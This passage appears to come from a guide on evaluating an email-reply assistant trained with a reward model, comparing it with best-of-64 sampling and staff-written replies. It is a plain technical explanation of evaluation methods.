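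The owner should then compare the two sets of replies blind, as in the earlier test with staff replies. If the owner prefers the trained policy's replies, the reward model is probably overrating the selected drafts, and training harder against it would make the assistant worse.

A trained policy that beats best-of-64 may still score below what is achievable, because the starting policy may never produce the best replies. Comparing it with replies written by the staff is a better test. The company can also sample 64 drafts from the trained policy. If the best draft scores much higher than the policy's usual reply, the policy can write better emails but does so too rarely, and training it to imitate the best drafts may help. If all 64 are nearly identical, training has removed the variety that makes selection useful, and the starting policy is the better source of drafts.
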